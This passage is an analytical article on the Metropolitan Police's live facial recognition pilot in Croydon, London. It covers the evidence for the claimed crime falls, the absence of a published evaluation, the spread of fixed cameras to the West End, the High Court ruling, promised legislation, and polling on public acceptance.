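Superintendent Luke Dillon, who speaks for the Met in south London, said the reductions showed "the power of the technology". Matthew Sims, the chief executive of Croydon BID, also credited partnership working and proactive policing. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) noted that the Met had given no evidence directly linking the fall in violence against women and girls to LFR.

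The Met based the claim on comparing one winter with the winter before. It named no control area (a similar place without the cameras), so there is no way to tell what would have happened anyway. It also gave percentages without the number of offences. A 21 per cent fall could easily be chance if it was from 100 offences to 79, but almost certainly not if it was from 1,000 to 790.

The previous winter is also an odd baseline, because Croydon already had LFR then. Garbett's count implies about one van deployment a fortnight in the borough, compared with roughly one deployment a week in the pilot. So the 10.5 per cent fall is at most the effect of using LFR more often and from lampposts. The improvement also didn't grow as arrests accumulated. If the January and May figures cover the same area and crime was spread evenly over the six months, a fall of 12 per cent in the first half implies a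 fall of about 9 per cent in the second.

Crime also fell elsewhere in London. *London's mayor says falling crime shows the city is safe* (Lawless, 2026) reported that "neighbourhood crime", which includes phone theft, pickpocketing, residential burglary and vehicle crime, fell by 14 per cent across the city in the year to June 2026. It fell by a quarter in Camden and by more than a third in Westminster. Neither borough had the Met's fixed cameras during the pilot, though LFR vans visited both. The fall of 10.5 per cent looks unremarkable beside these figures, but they cover a narrower set of crimes and a longer period than Croydon's, so they don't prove that Fairfield merely followed the trend.

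Shoplifting may be an exception. Dillon told the BBC that it had "certainly" fallen in Croydon. The London Assembly's *Sharp rise in shoplifting in London* (2026), published in September, announced that members would question the deputy mayor about the increase. If shoplifting fell in Croydon while it rose across London over the same months, that would be better evidence for the cameras than anything in the Met's releases. The Met has not published the local shoplifting figures needed to show this, nor has it given any figure for the rest of Croydon, the most obvious comparison.

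The town centre also had plenty of other policing. In 2025 the Greater London Authority announced extra police and council staff that summer for 32 town centres and high streets, including Croydon's. The Metropolitan Police's *Arrests up by a third during Met Police summer crime crackdown* listed Croydon town centre among 20 hotspots with "intensified multi-agency action", where the force said offending was already down. In a letter to residents late that year, the force counted 385 charges, cautions or other actions in domestic abuse cases across the borough, more than double the previous year's figure. Much violence against women and girls is domestic abuse, so this action is at least as plausible a reason for the 21 per cent fall as cameras on a shopping street.

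LFR could still have helped. Locking up a few prolific offenders can prevent a lot of crime, and the cameras might deter people from offending even when switched off. But deterred thieves may have moved from North End to places like Thornton Heath or Sutton, which would improve Fairfield's figures without making London safer. The Met published nothing on neighbouring areas that would show whether this happened.

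### The missing evaluation

In January the Met promised an evaluation of the pilot's effectiveness "in the coming months". In May it announced that it would keep using the cameras, and in June its *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* repeated the pilot's results alongside the plan for the West End. By November the Met's web page on facial recognition listed the 2025 annual report, policies and impact assessments, but no evaluation of the Croydon pilot. The Met may have carried one out internally, but it does not appear to have published it.

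A useful evaluation would not have been especially hard to design. The simplest would use several years of monthly offence counts to compare the change in Fairfield during the pilot with the change in similar town centres that had the same extra policing but no fixed cameras. Counts for the surrounding wards would show whether crime had moved there.

Even then, any effect of a deployment could come from the group of police standing on North End rather than from the cameras. To separate the two, the Met could have the same number of officers patrol with the cameras running on some randomly chosen days and without them on others. This would show whether the cameras deter crime on the day, but not whether arrests reduce it over the following months, because any such reduction would also affect the days without cameras. To measure the longer effect, the Met would need to install cameras at several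 hotspots in random order and compare the places that had them with those still waiting. It would also have to start recording officer hours.

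## How the pilot became routine and spread beyond Croydon

In January 2026, during the pilot, the Metropolitan Police said it had no plans to extend the trial. In May, after the pilot had ended, the Met said the Croydon cameras would stay in regular use. On 23 June it announced that the West End and Soho would have fixed cameras by December, and that the rollout across London would speed up from 2027, at sites it would choose with local councils. Big Brother Watch (2026), citing the Guardian, reported that the plan covered six more areas in the coming year.

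The January statement may have been accurate, if nobody had yet made the decision. But in March 2025, before the pilot began, Superintendent Carr had written of making LFR "business as usual", so regular use was already an aim. On 21 April, three weeks after the pilot ended, the High Court upheld the Met's 2024 policy. The June announcement cited both the ruling and the Croydon results, though the Met had published no evaluation of the pilot.

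### Oxford Street, Soho and the West End

Oxford Street became part of the plans through the mayor's scheme to pedestrianise it. When Sadiq Khan outlined the scheme in March, facial recognition was unconfirmed but still possible, according to a Metro report cited by Big Brother Watch (2026). Big Brother Watch also summarised a Guardian report that by 12 August Khan wanted permanent cameras there. In October, Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a surveillance newsletter issue, linked to several news stories on the plan and gave December as the start date.

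Khan has said the mayor's role is to scrutinise the Met's use of LFR, but this is harder when the mayor has asked for the cameras as part of a flagship project.

The West End and Soho cameras may not be on yet. On 4 November Inside Croydon reported that they were still planned for December, and the Met does not appear to have announced a start by the first days of that month.

The Met has also not said how many cameras there will be. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reported "dozens" for central London, while the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026) reported hundreds on Oxford Street alone. "Dozens" is more plausible, because it comes from a local paper covering the announcement and because the Met used 15 cameras for two sites in Croydon.

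It is also unclear who will pay. Dee Corsi, the chief executive of New West End Company, which represents businesses in the area, said in June that the company was working with the Met to "explore funding opportunities". The company is spending £23 million on security over five years, but that isn't a budget for cameras, as Corsi said LFR would complement the investment. If businesses do pay, areas with wealthy shops could get cameras before areas with as much crime but no such backers. Each site would still have to qualify under the 2024 policy, but the policy doesn't set an order of priority among qualifying sites.

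### "Static" but not permanent

The Met now calls the cameras "static" and says they "will not be permanent in any one location". If crime patterns change, officers can move them to a new hotspot.

The Met can move a camera bolted to a lamppost, but it may rarely have a reason to. Part of a hotspot's score comes from three years of crime counts, so a place is unlikely to drop out of the top quarter quickly, even if the cameras reduce crime. Busy shopping streets also tend to attract theft year after year. The Met was still running deployments on North End in Croydon in October 2026, a year after the launch. If it moves cameras elsewhere, people there will have no more say than Croydon's residents had, unless the Met changes how it consults.

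### Why the High Court upheld the policy

Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch and Shaun Thompson, whom officers stopped after the software mistook him for his brother, began their case in May 2024, originally against the Met's previous policy. The Met accepted that parts of that policy were not clearly expressed and asked the court to pause the case during a review. It brought in the current policy that September and later paid Thompson a settlement. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* credits the legal action with the change, but Holgate and Farbey note that the Met had decided to review the policy in March 2024, two months before the claim.

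The remaining case was about the new policy. Thompson and Carlo relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (Article 8), freedom of expression (Article 10) and freedom of assembly (Article 11). The state may interfere with these rights only under rules that people can find, understand and use to foresee roughly what officers will do. The rules can leave officers some choice, but not so much that officers in effect set their own limits.

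The Court of Appeal had applied this test to facial recognition in 2020, in a case that Ed Bridges brought against South Wales Police. It ruled against the force because the force's rules did not properly settle who could be on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras. Dan Squires, who had been Bridges's lead barrister, also led Thompson and Carlo's case and argued that the Met's policy was little better. Thompson and Carlo accepted that the Met has the power to use LFR but complained that the hotspot rules let officers pick virtually any crowded place in London.

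Holgate and Farbey rejected this for three main reasons. The policy's rules on purpose, watchlists and places all apply at once, so qualifying as a hotspot is never enough by itself. The Met can put people suspected of less serious crimes on a watchlist only if those types of crime are a problem at that hotspot. An authorising officer must also decide, for every deployment, whether the interference with people's rights is proportionate.

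Squires also argued that "operational experience", which the Met can use to identify a hotspot, was too subjective. The judges took it to mean the force's collective knowledge of London, not one officer's hunch. They added that this experience must still indicate that the area is in the top quarter for crime.

The judges' reasoning is weaker on one point. The Met's barrister conceded that some people, including anyone wanted by the courts, can go on a watchlist wherever the cameras are. The judges replied that if police can use a list to find some people, adding other names causes "no more or less intrusion" on the rights of innocent people. But earlier in the judgment they cite the National Physical Laboratory's test, in which a longer list produced more false matches. The extra risk is small, given how few false alerts the Met records, and it probably wouldn't have changed the result of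 a case about clarity, but it is relevant to whether such long lists are justified.

### What the court did not decide

The June announcement said the court had found that the policy complies with human rights law. That is a fair summary, but the ruling was narrower than it suggests. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that LFR was disproportionate, so the judges did not consider whether the arrests justify scanning so many people. The judges said they were not ruling on the merits of LFR.

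The judges also did not decide whether the Met had complied with its equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. Thompson and Carlo did not raise the duty, though Squires did suggest that the policy could lead to more deployments in areas where ethnic minorities live. The judges found this point "no more than faintly asserted", but accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could be unlawful. Garbett's figures on where the Met sends its cameras could therefore still matter in a better-prepared case. Page (2026), a law lecturer at Birmingham, calls this a missed opportunity in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*.

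For Croydon, the judgment's most important omission is fixed cameras. Carlo feared that the police could replace or upgrade existing street cameras to run LFR. She and Thompson asked the judges to consider what could follow from permanent systems such as Croydon's, and from linking LFR to ordinary CCTV. The judges declined to consider either because it "would involve speculation".

The judges did not examine the expansion because the Court of Appeal had said in the Bridges case that courts should not rule on hypothetical future uses. But little about the expansion was hypothetical by the hearing in late January 2026, when the Croydon cameras had been running for nearly four months and Hammersmith and Fulham council had announced its plan to add LFR to CCTV. In June Westminster council welcomed the West End plan, saying it would enhance its CCTV networks and embrace AI. The Met is citing the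 ruling to support an expansion that the judges chose not to examine. Page argues that the policy mainly addresses mobile deployments and needs amending for permanent ones.

Fixed cameras can also scan the same person repeatedly. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal called the effect on a passer-by who triggers no alert negligible, and said it did not become weightier because many other people were also affected. That reasoning covers a crowd of people scanned once each, but a shop worker who walked along North End during every deployment in the Met's 2026 log would have been scanned at least 30 times by mid-October. Under the Met's policy, the authorising officer assesses the proposed deployment, so each of 30 approvals could look reasonable without anyone considering the total.

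Thompson decided on the day of the judgment to appeal, according to Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, and the group began raising money for the appeal. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have announced whether it will hear the case.

### How much of London the cameras could reach

Lindsey Chiswick told the court that even the Met's figure for the usable parts of hotspots, 7.6 per cent of London or about 120 square kilometres, was too high. The Met's model could not account for trees blocking the view, or for pavements too narrow or cluttered for a van.

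A camera on a lamppost takes up no pavement and doesn't need a van. Trees can still block its view, but fixed cameras bring the usable area closer to the full 7.6 per cent. The total could be higher if the Met's model excluded places that vans couldn't reach. The Met does not appear to have published a new estimate.

The ruling wouldn't stop the Met from using all of that area. Holgate and Farbey saw "no inherent link" between how much of London a policy covers and whether it is lawful, and they refused to admit Martin Utley's higher estimates as evidence.

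The shortage of vans has probably restricted LFR more than the map has. Under the policy, a central group chaired by a deputy assistant commissioner considers bids from across the force for policing resources, including LFR. Fixed cameras reduce the need for vans but not for officers, though the Met could provide the officers by spending more or moving them from other work.

The Met also now puts less emphasis on crowds. Chiswick told the court that the force was "not interested in areas with high numbers of people", only in places likely to attract the people it was looking for. As evidence, she compared a deployment in Thornton Heath, where about nine faces a minute passed the camera, with one at the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush, where 97 did. Both places were hotspots, while busy attractions such as Tate Modern and Tower Bridge were not. The judges found this evidence powerful,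 and the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) repeats that footfall is not a criterion.

Two months after the ruling, the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said static cameras would help cut crime in "high-footfall areas in central London". A busy street must still legally qualify as a hotspot, but the Met has a practical reason to favour busy streets among the places that qualify, because cameras there can check more faces per hour. On North End, they checked about 87 a minute.

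### The law that Sarah Jones has promised

The Home Office's consultation on new rules for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies closed in February 2026. The government had not responded by 4 November and does not appear to have done so since. That day Inside Croydon reported that the policing minister, Sarah Jones, had told the BBC that legislation would replace a "patchwork" of existing laws with "parameters and principles".

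Jones, whose constituency includes North End, welcomed the High Court ruling in April, according to Inside Croydon. The new law would set out what the police can use LFR for and provide "some oversight", probably through an independent watchdog. Jones said the police should not use LFR to find someone with an unpaid parking fine.

Few people would object to a ban on using the cameras to chase parking fines. Whether to scan a whole high street for people wanted for theft or a missed court date, who account for many of the arrests, is a harder decision. In the reported remarks, Jones did not mention judicial approval or limiting watchlists to serious crime, both of which Liberty had asked for in 2025. A serious-crime limit would shorten the watchlists and probably reduce arrests considerably, so including it would be a better sign of a strict law than banning the pursuit of parking fines.

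Data protection law, human rights law and the Met's own policy already apply to live facial recognition, so Inside Croydon overstates the case when it writes that police use it "without any legal safeguards". But the Met can rewrite its policy without a vote in Parliament, as it did in 2024. A new Act could set limits that the Met can't change.

### Whether people are getting used to it

Critics who say LFR is becoming normal argue that the police are expanding its use before Parliament sets limits, and that this makes strict limits harder to impose later. They also argue that the public may come to accept having their faces checked as an ordinary part of going out.

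The first claim is well supported. The Met announced the West End cameras more than four months before Jones described the law. In Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026), critics accused the police of "rushing ahead" without regulation. Akiko Hart, Liberty's director, told Foot that safeguards should have come before any cameras in town centres and that the Met should pause until there is a law. Big Brother Watch welcomed the promise of legislation but was alarmed by the government's commitment to a fivefold increase in the technology.

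By the time Parliament votes, the Met may have fixed cameras in several parts of London and thousands of arrests to cite in support of them. It will also have experience with other facial recognition tools. In November Privacy International (2026) reported that the Met had begun giving 100 officers facial recognition on their mobile devices to identify people. Officers use these devices on individuals rather than whole crowds, but this is another six-month trial starting before Parliament has legislated.

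The Met responds that it can't wait. Rowley argued in June that criminals are quick to exploit new technology and that policing will fail if it can't keep pace, as Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reported. The Met also points to the court's approval and to its own safeguards, some of which have become stricter as use has grown. Big Brother Watch acknowledges that the 2024 policy removed broad watchlist categories, including one for "associates" of people already on a list. However, the Met made those changes while facing a legal challenge, and it may not face one next time.

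There is less evidence for the claim about public acceptance. The Met has cited 85 per cent support among Londoners, and in June Rowley put it at "around 80 per cent". The June announcement doesn't give the survey's question, date or size. In August, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reported polling in which most Londoners had concerns about facial recognition, including errors, racial bias, privacy and surveillance.

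Both results can be true. If 80 per cent of Londoners support LFR and more than half have concerns about it, at least 30 per cent must be in both groups. Someone can want the police to catch a wanted rapist and still worry about being stopped by mistake, and which view they express will depend on whether they are asked about support or concerns. Neither figure measures how many people want fixed cameras on their own high street before Parliament has passed a law, as the Met plans.

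The polls also can't show whether people are getting used to LFR. The Met's figure for support fell from 85 to about 80 per cent, but different questions or samples could explain the change. Even a rise in support would be ambiguous, because the arrests might have persuaded people, or people might have stopped objecting to something they couldn't prevent.

Some people respond by staying away. Carlo told the court that she skipped a demonstration at the King's Coronation after the Met said it would use LFR there. This limited her freedom to protest, but she could at least choose not to go. People who work or shop on North End would find the cameras much harder to avoid, so their walking past is little evidence of whether they approve.
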